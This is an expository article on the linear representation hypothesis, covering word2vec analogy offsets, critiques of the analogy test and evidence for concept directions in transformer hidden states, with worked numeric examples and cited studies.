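# From word2vec offsets to linear concept directions in transformer language models

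## What do a word offset and a concept direction each claim?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks, including large language models, represent a concept such as "female", "past tense" or "French" as a direction in their internal activations, the long lists of numbers they compute as they process a text. Much of the research on reading and controlling language models assumes some version of this. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many accounts trace the idea to a result from 2013, when researchers took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and got a vector close to the one for "queen". Because that result concerned single words in networks far simpler than today's, its claim needs to be stated separately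 from that of the newer hypothesis.

### Word vectors and the offset test

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from a fixed origin. Two numbers give an arrow on a sheet of paper. Word vectors usually have between fifty and a thousand or so, but addition and subtraction work the same way, entry by entry. To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

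cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths, and it is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

A static embedding gives each word one vector, the same in every sentence, so "bank" has a single vector for rivers and for money. The best-known static embeddings come from word2vec, a pair of small networks that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues built at Google and described in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Both networks learn by predicting words from their neighbours. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, and predicts the missing word. The skip-gram model takes one word and predicts the words around it, up to ten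 places away on either side, with less weight on the distant ones. After each prediction, training shifts the vectors slightly to raise the correct word's score. The largest runs used about 6 billion words of Google News. Training uses no labels for what words mean, but words that appear near similar words have to make similar predictions, so they end up with similar vectors.

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) first found the famous analogy in a recurrent language model rather than in word2vec. A recurrent model reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Their word vectors were the columns of the network's input matrix, which serves as a lookup table for incoming words. The test did not use the running summary, which depends on all the preceding text. The first published offsets were therefore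 offsets between static embeddings, although the network also had context-dependent states.

The three researchers noticed that pairs of words in the same relation seemed to differ by the same vector, called an offset. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". They turned this observation into a test. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they scaled the three vectors to length one, computed y = b − a + c, and returned the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", with invented two-dimensional vectors of (−0.8, −0.6) for "man", (−0.8, 0.6) for "woman" and (0.8, −0.6) for "king", y is (0.8, 0.6).

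| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to y |
|---|---|---|
| man | (−0.8, −0.6) | −1.00 |
| woman | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 |
| king | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 |
| throne | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| queen | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |

The test returns "queen", although the offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1.2) and the offset from "king" to "queen" is different, at (−0.2, 1.4). If we add "princess" to the vocabulary at (0.7, 0.7), its similarity to y is 0.99 and the test returns the wrong word, even though the other vectors have not changed. The claim behind the test is that a relation corresponds to one constant offset, but the score only measures whether the right word is nearest to the computed point.

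The best recurrent vectors correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 questions, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. All the questions were about grammar (good and better, year and years, see and saw), so king and queen illustrated the method but were not part of the scored set. The word2vec paper followed with 19,544 questions in fourteen categories, one of them for male and female pairs such as brother and sister. It also briefly mentioned that the search excludes the question words as answers, which later proved important. With the same training text and vector length, the recurrent model correctly answered 9% of the questions about meaning and 36% of those about grammar, compared with 55% and 59% for skip-gram. That gap may be why the analogy is now associated with word2vec.

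### Hidden states and concept directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. It begins much as the 2013 networks did, by looking up one fixed vector for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state.

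Işık (2026), in the lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, gives a toy example of a layer processing the name Michael Jordan. The feed-forward part checks the incoming vector for "Michael", for "Jordan" and for the two together. If it finds them, it adds a vector that stands for "plays basketball". The example assumes that each of these facts has its own direction. Researchers find this assumption attractive because it would let a layer detect a fact with one multiplication and record another with one addition.

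The final layer of a transformer is the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the last hidden state h with each token's vector u, and the probability of that token is proportional to exp(h · u). A transformer thus has a table of static vectors at both its input and its output. The hidden states in between depend on context, so the hidden state for "bank" after "river" differs from the one after "savings".

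A concept direction is a direction among these hidden states that is supposed to stand for one concept. If a model has one for "female", then the hidden states for a text about a queen should lie further along it than those for the same text about a king. A concept direction has to be specified more carefully than a word offset because "queen" no longer has a single vector. One has to state the model, the layer, the token position and which texts count as carrying the concept. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation are only well defined once these choices are stated, and they use gender as an example. Some researchers have studied whether masculine nouns can be turned into feminine ones, while others have studied the bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Both groups use the word "gender", but the directions they find need not be the same.

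### Three meanings of "linear"

The word "linear" covers several claims. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Veitch recalls setting out to learn whether the linear representation hypothesis was true and soon having to ask what it meant. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) call it a family of hypotheses, each of which can be correct without supporting the others.

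In the oldest sense, a concept is linear if the difference between the two vectors is about the same for every pair of inputs that differ only in that concept (counterfactual pairs, such as king and queen). This is the word2vec claim, and the same claim can be made about hidden states.

"Linear" can also mean that a simple formula reads the concept off. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict some property, for instance whether the next word will be English or French. A probe can succeed where the displacement claim fails. Put "king" at (0, 0), "man" at (0, 5), "woman" at (1, 0) and "queen" at (1, 5). The first number alone separates male from female perfectly, yet the step from king to queen is (1, 5) and the step from man to woman is (1, −5), almost the opposite direction. The reverse also happens. Place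 "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Now the displacement is always exactly 1, and no single cut-off divides the male words from the female ones. (Probes and displacements also behave differently when one changes the coordinates of the space, which makes it risky to compare them as if they were the same kind of arrow.)

The most demanding meaning treats a concept as an ingredient. Here a hidden state is a weighted sum,

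h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each W is the vector of one concept, and each x is the amount of that concept present. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), broke this idea into two conditions, which Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes in full in order to challenge them. Under "composition as addition", a network represents feedback in an informal style by adding a vector for feedback to a vector for informal style. Under "intensity as scaling", more of a concept means a longer vector in the same direction, so that a passage which is only probably about Monday contains a smaller amount of the Monday vector than one which plainly is. Neither condition requires a concept to occupy a single dimension. Olah regards the additive behaviour as the deeper property, and admits that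 Anthropic's own earlier definition had run the two together.

If the ingredient claim holds, pairs of texts that differ only by a fixed amount of one concept will have representations that differ by a fixed multiple of that concept's vector. But constant offsets don't imply the ingredient claim. An offset compares only two end points, such as male and female, so it doesn't establish how the model would represent an intermediate degree of the concept, or what would happen if the offset were added to a state that already represents many other concepts.

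The ingredient claim also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. When many concepts share a space, a probe for one of them also picks up traces of the others, and the traces accumulate. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives how many neurons a layer needs to store m features by addition when at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons suffice. If a linear probe must be able to read every feature, the number has to grow roughly with k², so ten times as many active features would need about a hundred times as many neurons instead of about ten times as many. The theorem covers what is possible in principle, not how trained models arrange their features, but it shows that storing a feature as an added vector doesn't ensure that a linear probe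 can read it.

### The strong form and the weak form

The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many concepts it covers. In the essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes two versions. Under the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are linear directions; under the strong form, all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because a long list of linear examples does not show that linear features are typical. Smith later wished the essay had been more confident, and suggested that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

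The strong and weak forms require very different evidence. Clear cases of non-linear features count directly against "all", and enough of them would also refute "the vast majority". The weak form, read literally, needs only one good example, and it is hard to imagine what could refute it. Smith conceded something close to this in a reply to readers, reducing the weak form to the statement that one can often find fairly uncontroversial cases of a network using a linear direction. Lee and colleagues consider the weak form harder to handle because success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. Most of what researchers want to know lies between the two forms: which concepts are linear, in which models and layers, and in which of the three senses.

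### How word analogies could support the claim about transformers

Writers who connect word analogies to concept directions seldom explain the inference from one to the other. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) cites 2013 work by Mikolov's group for the ingredient claim, that networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors. The offset test, however, examined only displacements between word vectors. Olah more loosely describes a cluster of intuitions that goes back to the word embedding results and beyond. Such citations could rest on at least three arguments.

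On the simplest reading, the word2vec analogies are an instance of the linear representation hypothesis. Word2vec is a neural network, and its male–female offset is a direction. If that offset is real, at least one network represents at least one concept linearly, in the sense of a displacement between word vectors. That is enough to establish the weak form of the hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general, but establishing it for transformers would require finding the same offsets inside one.

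The analogies could instead support a generalisation from word2vec, an earlier kind of network, to transformers. The strength of that generalisation depends on how similar the two are and on whether the relations that worked were typical of relations in general. Both kinds of network learn from unlabelled text by predicting words, but word2vec lacks the non-linear layers and context-dependent states that the hypothesis is mostly about. Lee and colleagues add that language models keep being replaced while researchers gather evidence, a difficulty physicists don't face because the universe they study stays the same.

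Finally, the analogies might have a cause that is also present in transformers. Perhaps something in the statistics of text, or in the practice of scoring words by dot products, pushes any word-predicting network towards constant offsets. Transformers should then show them too, and even an untidy result from 2013 would be evidence about transformers. This argument draws the strongest conclusion from the old evidence, but it also needs the most additional support, because it requires both an explanation of why the offsets arise in word2vec and independent grounds for thinking that the same process operates in a transformer. The process might also operate in only some parts of a transformer. It is most likely to operate at the last hidden state, which meets the unembedding in a dot product much like word2vec's own, and is much less certain to do so in the middle layers, where researchers do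 much of their probing and steering.

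## How strong was the evidence from word2vec analogies?

All three arguments from word analogies to transformers depend on the assumption that word2vec has constant offsets. The evidence was accuracy on the offset test. Between 2014 and 2020, several groups examined what else could produce correct answers, and they found that much of the accuracy came from related words having similar vectors. With better measurements, the offsets still showed some regularity, mainly for grammatical relations.

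### How the test can succeed without parallel offsets

Call the four words of a question a, a*, b and b*, as in "apple (a) is to apples (a*) as car (b) is to cars (b*)". In this notation, the test returns the word x closest to y = b + a* − a. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that when all vectors have length one, this is the same as choosing the x with the highest value of

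cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

When the word vectors have length one, the cosine of x and y is x · y divided by the length of y, which is the same for every candidate x and so doesn't affect the ranking. The dot product x · y expands to x · b − x · a + x · a*. The offsets no longer appear in this form. A word scores highly by being similar to b and a* and dissimilar to a, and one large similarity can outweigh the others.

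Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", for which their word2vec vectors gave Mosul, a large Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. Iraq was slightly more similar to England than Mosul was (0.153 against 0.130) and slightly less similar to London (0.130 against 0.141), as the analogy requires. But Mosul scored higher overall because it was much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631). Multiplying and dividing the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them raised accuracy on the word2vec question set from 62.7% to 66.7% with the same vectors.

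The same mechanism can produce right answers. In the following invented example every vector has length one, and y is (1, 0, −0.4, 0.8).

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to y |
|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| cars | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.45 |
| apples | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.30 |
| road | (0.28, −0.96, 0, 0) | 0.21 |
| apple | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −0.30 |

The offset from "apple" to "apples" is (0, 0, −0.4, 0.8), and the offset from "car" to "cars" is (−0.4, 0.8, 0, 0). They are perpendicular, since their dot product is zero. The test still gives the right answer because it leaves out the three question words, and of the two words that remain, "cars" is closer to "car" than "road" is. The "apple" offset doesn't affect the answer. If we subtract it from "car" instead of adding it, the similarity of "cars" to the new point is still 0.45 and the test still returns "cars".

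### How much the offset adds

To find out how often this happens with real vectors, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, compared the offset method with baselines that don't add the offset. One baseline ignores a and a* and returns the nearest neighbour of b. Another ignores only a and searches near b + a*. A third subtracts the offset from b. Linzen tested all of them on the fourteen categories of the word2vec question set, using skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages.

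For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was the right answer 70% of the time, and moving in the wrong direction still gave the right answer 45% of the time. A high score on plurals is therefore weak evidence that the step from singular to plural is a constant vector. It may only mean that the two forms of a noun lie close together.

However, plurals were the most extreme case. Over the whole set, the offset method answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour of b and 31% for the search near b + a*. Linzen also tested vectors from a skip-gram model that looked two words to either side instead of five. With these, the offset method scored 53%, but the two baselines scored 11% and 12%. The two-word vectors gave stronger evidence for offsets despite their lower accuracy, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how regular the offsets are.

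Linzen then reversed the questions, and accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17 on US cities and their states and from 0.90 to 0.53 on common capitals. Reversing the offset from "Chicago" to "Illinois" changes only its sign, so parallel offsets stay parallel, and accuracy would not have changed if the test measured only whether they were parallel. A state has many cities, so on the reversed questions the method has to pick out one word among many nearby ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.11 across categories, and the offset method tended to lose most where the nearest-neighbour baseline lost most (a correlation of 0.72).

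### Why accuracy fell on a broader set of relations

Even with the questions in their original direction, Linzen's accuracies ranged from 13% to 90% across categories, so an overall score depends heavily on which relations the test includes. In the word2vec set, two of the fourteen categories ask about countries and their capitals, and they make up 57% of the questions about meaning.

*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which gives nearly 100,000 questions. Ten relations are inflectional and link grammatical forms of one word (student, students). Ten are derivational and form new words with a prefix or suffix (create, recreate). Ten are encyclopedic and concern facts about the world (Athens,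 Greece), and ten are lexicographic, the kind a dictionary or thesaurus records (sofa, couch).

Gladkova and colleagues tested GloVe, a 2014 method that learns static embeddings from counts of how often words occur near each other. The vectors scored 80.4% on the word2vec questions and 28.5% on BATS. Since the vectors were the same, the difference must lie in the questions. The older set consists largely of inflections and capitals, the relations that static embeddings handle best. In a second model, which they computed directly from word counts, accuracy was 79% for capitals, 25% for male and female words such as king and queen, and zero for animals and their shelters, such as fox and den.

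A low score can also result from an ambiguous question rather than poor vectors. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give the example "trout is to river as lion is to what?" "Den", "savanna" and "zoo" are all defensible answers. BATS accepts several answers to many of its questions about meaning, but no list can include every defensible answer.

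Rogers and colleagues then examined which questions succeeded. With the standard GloVe vectors, accuracy was 1.3% when the cosine similarity between b and b* was below 0.1, 17% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 77% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8. We would expect this pattern if the test mostly finds near neighbours, but it doesn't rule out constant offsets. If "car" and "cars" differ in only one respect, their vectors should be similar, so closeness is also a consequence of the structure the test is meant to detect.

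Their example of "marry" and "remarry" avoids this ambiguity because it keeps b and b* fixed. They took ten verb pairs with the prefix "re-" and added each pair's offset to "marry". Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" led to "remarry". The offset from "acquire" to "reacquire" led to "fiancée", the one from "tell" to "retell" led to "betrothed", and several others led to "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the offsets must have differed. The margins were small, and one family of verbs doesn't establish how irregular offsets are in general, but the example shows that a perfectly regular spelling rule need not correspond to a constant offset.

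Embeddings can also contain information that the offset test misses. Rogers and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the kind of word required (for king and queen, words for women), then picked the member of that class closest to b. This method answered 44% of the BATS questions correctly, compared with 26% for the offset method on the same vectors. Because it is closer to a probe than to an offset, its higher score suggests that a static embedding can group words by a property even when no single offset maps each word to its partner.

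### Why the nearest word is usually one of the question words

The 2013 test excluded a, a* and b as answers. When Linzen allowed them, the word nearest to y was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found that allowing all three words lowered the accuracy of GloVe vectors on the word2vec questions from 72% to 19%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, measured a drop from 74% to 21% with Google's released word2vec vectors.

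Nissim and colleagues were mainly concerned with social bias. Researchers had often cited completions such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" as proof that embeddings absorb stereotypes. But the usual software could not have returned "computer programmer", because it excludes any word that appears in the question. When they removed this restriction, the answer was "computer programmer". The answer to "He is to doctor as she is to what?" likewise changed from "nurse" to "doctor". They also checked the biased completions in a 2019 paper on race and religion, and found that some of the reported words ranked 212th or even 7,172nd on average. They accept that embeddings contain human biases, which other methods detect, but consider analogies a poor way to measure them.

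Excluding the question words from the possible answers is reasonable if the aim is to solve analogies, since a person would do the same, but it is a problem when researchers treat the score as evidence about geometry. Adding a* − a to b was supposed to give a vector near b*, but in most cases the result is still closer to b.

Rogers and colleagues and Schluter both suggested that the offsets are too short to leave the neighbourhood of b. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, disagreed. The offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so if the one from b to b* is long enough to reach b*, the one from a to a* should be too. They also found that offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors themselves, which means the problem must be direction. To locate it, they wrote oₐ for the offset a* − a and o_b for b* − b, and split the unscaled score of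 the correct answer into three terms:

y · b* = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

The term b · b* measures how similar the two words of the pair are. The term oₐ · o_b measures how well the offsets agree, which is what the test was meant to detect. The remaining term, oₐ · b, doesn't involve b*. In the example with apples and cars, the three terms are 0.6, 0 and 0. Fournier and colleagues computed them for the word2vec vectors on all 40 BATS relations. The similarity of the pair was large. The agreement between offsets was almost always smaller, but was positive for every relation.

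A similar calculation explains why b usually wins. For vectors of length one,

y · b* − y · b = oₐ · o_b − (1 − cos(b, b*))

so b* beats b only if the agreement between the offsets is greater than the cosine distance between b and b*. When the two offsets are equally long, this condition has a simple geometric meaning. Picture b as one corner of a triangle, with b* and y at the same distance from it in different directions. The point y is closer to b* than to b only if the angle between those directions is less than 60 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine above 0.5. In word2vec the average cosine between offsets is about 0.3 for inflections, the most regular group, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Offsets can therefore have a good deal in common and still fail the test once b is allowed as an answer. The drop to around 20% refutes the idea that b + a* − a lands on b*, but it leaves open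 whether the offsets share a direction to a lesser degree.

### Measuring the offsets themselves

One remedy is to compare only directions. Levy and Goldberg had already tried this by searching for the word x whose offset from b points most nearly the same way as a* − a. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 14.5% on the word2vec questions, and from 54.0% to 9.3% on the grammar questions of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. These drops are less damning than they look, because direction without distance is a poor way to pick one word from a vocabulary of 189,533. If we start at "king" and look in the direction from "man" to "woman", we are likely to find many words for women, most of them not royal. On another task, which only required ranking given word pairs by how well they fit a relation, direction alone did better than the standard formula (44.8% against 38.5%).

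Pictures of parallel lines between countries and capitals are no more reliable. Researchers usually make them with principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the plane where they vary most. Schluter points out that with just two clusters of words, this plane tends to run through both, and the lines between them look roughly parallel whichever words they join.

Schluter imagines swapping the vectors of "Dane", "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" among themselves while leaving the words for languages in place. The average similarity within the group of nationalities would be exactly the same, but "Danish" would no longer stand to "Dane" as "French" does to "Frenchman". This shows that words can form good groups without any regular pairing between those groups. Schluter also concludes that a method which learns to group similar words has no reason to produce analogies. That is too strong,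 because "Dane" and "Danish" presumably appear near many of the same words, such as "Copenhagen", and the swapped vectors would no longer reflect this.

Fournier and colleagues made this distinction measurable with two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine similarity between all offsets within one relation. If N is the number of word pairs and oᵢ is the offset of pair i, scaled to length one, then

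OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in unrelated directions. But a high value is not enough to establish a relation. Suppose France and China lie at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and two capitals lie at (10, 0) and (10, 1). However we pair the countries and capitals, the two offsets have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, because the countries are far from the capitals.

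The pairing consistency score corrects for this. Fournier and colleagues kept the first words of a relation in place and shuffled the second words, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Ottawa. They made 50 shuffled versions of each relation and compared the cosine similarities among the true offsets with those among the shuffled ones:

PCS = (1/50) Σₛ AUC(true similarities, shuffled similarities in version s)

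The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a similarity drawn at random from the true set is higher than one drawn from the shuffled set. A score of 0.5 means the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means the true offsets are always more parallel than the shuffled ones.

As a check, they also computed both scores for artificial relations with no correct pairing. Pairs of entirely random words had a concentration of zero. But when only the first word of each pair was random and the second came from a real category, the concentration was positive, because it is enough for one end of the offsets to lie in a compact region. When they joined the first words of one encyclopedic relation to the second words of another, the concentration was 0.260, higher than the 0.198 of the real encyclopedic relations. Pairing consistency stayed at 0.5 for all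 the artificial relations, as it should. These are the results for the word2vec vectors:

| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

### Which relations have regular offsets

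The evidence is clearest for inflections, such as singular to plural or present to past. The offsets of two true word pairs are more parallel than those of two shuffled pairs about 85% of the time, so word2vec has a direction for these changes in addition to placing the two forms close together. Derivations show the same regularity to a lesser degree.

For encyclopedic relations, shuffling the pairs reduces the concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170, so the offsets agree mainly because they run from one group of words to another. The standard test nonetheless makes these relations look more consistent than derivational ones, because word2vec answers more of their questions correctly (20% against 16%). Accuracy on capitals depends heavily on countries and capitals forming separate groups, and on each capital lying fairly close to its own country.

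Analogy accuracy on lexicographic relations is barely above chance. Synonyms do poorly because the relation holds equally in both directions, so it cannot have a constant offset. If the offset from "sofa" to "couch" is v, the offset from "couch" to "sofa" is −v, and either order is equally valid.

The average of 0.559 over the ten encyclopedic relations in BATS doesn't show whether the famous offset between king and queen is typical of facts about the world or an accident. BATS counts male and female words as one of those ten relations, and the average could hide one regular relation among several irregular ones.

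Even where offsets are regular, they are far from constant. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the parallelism as weak, with offsets closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though above chance. Averaging can make it look stronger. Fournier and colleagues derived the average cosine between the individual offsets and their mean direction:

√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × OCS)

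With 50 pairs and a concentration of 0.295, the average similarity between an offset and the mean offset is about 0.56, almost twice the average similarity between two offsets. Offsets with no similarity to each other would still score 0.14, because each one contributes to the mean. A mean direction can therefore summarise a relation fairly well even when the offset of any single pair predicts the others poorly.

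### The input embeddings of transformers

The same measurements apply directly to the static vectors at a transformer's input. Fournier and colleagues also measured the input tables of two early transformers: Google's BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which predicts the next token. The pairing consistency scores were as follows.

| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
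|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| BERT, input table | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2, input table | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

BERT's scores are close to those of word2vec. GPT-2's input table has less regular offsets for inflections and more regular ones for derivations, and scores almost at chance for the other two types. GPT-2's pairing score of 0.651 shows that it has some of this structure, even though it answered only 12% of the inflectional questions on the standard test, against 69% for word2vec.

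This is direct evidence of regular word offsets inside a transformer, and it is again strongest for word forms. But it covers only the input vectors, before any attention or feed-forward layer has added to them. A later layer can supply the link between Athens and Greece even if the input vectors don't encode it, so we can't infer from near-chance scores for facts at the input how the hidden states represent those facts.

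## Do word analogies hold in the hidden states of a transformer?

After the input embedding table, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so repeating the offset test requires choosing a sentence for each word. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) ran this test on Llama-2-7b, which Meta released in 2023. They found much of the offset structure known from word2vec, but mainly after filtering the hidden states, and some relations failed in ways that no constant offset could fix.

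### Word arithmetic in Llama-2-7b

Feucht and colleagues ran the model separately on each word, after a fixed phrase. For capitals the phrase was "She travelled to", which gave inputs such as "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece". The phrase indicates that the word is a place but doesn't distinguish Athens from Greece. Without a phrase, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as money on its own. They took the hidden state at each word's last token, where the model has processed the whole word, to get one vector per word at each layer.

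They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest vector was Beijing's. Their test was easier than the 2013 one because the only candidates were the words in the task, which for common countries and capitals means 46 words instead of a whole vocabulary. It was harder because the question words were allowed as answers, so Beijing had to be closer to the result than China was. With static embeddings, allowing the question words had reduced accuracy to about 20%.

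Analogies about capitals, computed with raw hidden states, were correct 47% of the time. Feucht and colleagues suspected that the other information in a hidden state was interfering. For example, the state for "boat" has to represent that a boat is a vehicle that floats, but also that the word is lower-case, begins with "b" and rhymes with "coat". The invented example below shows how such information can spoil an analogy.

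| Word | Which country | Capital or not | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| China | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Beijing | 4 | 1 | −2 |

Athens − Greece + China is (4, 1, 4). This point is 6 units from Beijing and about 3.2 from China, so the test returns China. Without the spelling column, the result is (4, 1), which is exactly Beijing.

To find a suitable filter, Feucht and colleagues used the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. A head gives each earlier token a weight and then copies information from those tokens. Two matrices determine what it copies: V compresses a hidden state into a shorter vector, and O expands the result to full length again. Multiplying a hidden state by the product OV therefore extracts whatever that head would pass on. In earlier work the group had identified concept induction heads,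 which copy the meaning of a word, and token induction heads, which copy its literal tokens. They now added up the products for the 80 strongest concept heads,

L = Σ OₕVₕ

and did the arithmetic on Lx instead of on the hidden state x. Accuracy on capitals rose from 47% to 80%, about what the model itself achieves when it completes the task as text after five worked examples. For capitals and for family words such as uncle and aunt, the concept heads also did better than the token heads and better than the sum of all the heads in the model.

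The token heads did best when the relation changed a word's spelling. On analogies such as "code is to coding as dance is to dancing", Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy with the token heads and about 30% with raw states. The method worked on plural nouns with either set of heads, but on verb forms such as "search" and "searches" it worked only with the token heads. But for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither set did better than all the heads together. When the method failed on verb forms, the nearest word was often one of the words given in the analogy, an error that static embeddings also make.

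### What choosing a subspace does to the claim

The result supports a weaker claim than the one from 2013. Related words differ by a constant vector after a linear map has suppressed part of each hidden state, but at most roughly in the raw states. We would expect this if a hidden state is a sum of components, because the raw offset from Greece to Athens would then include a difference in spelling, which is unrelated to capital cities and varies from pair to pair.

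A filter can also create structure that wasn't there. Hidden states in Llama-2-7b have 4,096 entries, and a matrix fitted freely to 46 linearly independent vectors could map them to any 46 points, including perfect parallelograms. Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting the heads for how they copy text rather than for how well they solve analogies, and by taking the number of heads, 80, from their earlier work. The concept heads are also part of the model, so later layers receive the information they pass on. Feucht and colleagues still had some freedom, because the layer could differ between tasks.

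The summed matrix has full rank, so it doesn't strictly delete anything. But keeping only the 256 directions that it amplifies most didn't reduce accuracy. The structure therefore fits into about a sixteenth of the available dimensions.

Offsets can be very regular without any filter if the inputs differ in only one controlled way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, replaced one occupation at a time in sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In ModernBERT, a transformer that produces one vector per sentence, the offsets for the same replacement in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.3 in word2vec even for inflections. They also found sentence analogies in three language models, including Qwen3-8B, where they used the hidden state at the full stop.

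Zhang and McCoy explain the analogies by treating a sentence vector as a sum in which each word is bound to its grammatical role. If two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting their vectors cancels everything else, so the offset depends only on the old subject, the new subject and the subject role. The concept direction for replacing "actor" with "chef" therefore differs depending on whether the word is the subject or the object. Their test is less demanding than the king and queen analogy, since both sides of each analogy make the same word replacement. Constant offsets here show that the model represents a replacement consistently across sentences, but not that a relation such as male to female carries over to new words.

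### Relations that no offset can represent

Feucht and colleagues expected the category of opposites to fail because the relation, like synonymy, holds in both directions and so can't be a constant offset. But that doesn't fully explain the failure, because the negated word always comes second in the word2vec questions, as in "likely" and "unlikely", and a constant offset could represent adding "un-".

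Relations in which many subjects share one object are a clearer case. If adding v to the vector for the Eiffel Tower or to the vector for the Louvre gives the vector for France, then the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre must have the same vector.

A matrix can solve both problems. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested relation maps of the form

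R(s) = Ws + b

where s is the hidden state at the last token of the subject, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. A constant offset is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, so that R(s) = s + b. Other matrices can do more. W can erase the difference between the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and if "possible" and "impossible" lie at 1 and −1 on some axis, multiplying by −1 exchanges them.

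Hernandez and colleagues didn't train these maps on the correct answers. They derived them from the model's own computation, which takes the subject's state in a middle layer and produces the final state from which the model predicts the object. Call this computation F. Its Jacobian J is the matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes when one slightly changes each entry of the input. Near a known subject s₀,

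F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

which has the form Ws + b, with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. They averaged both over eight example subjects. The averaged matrix underestimated how strongly the output changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for their main model, GPT-J (2021).

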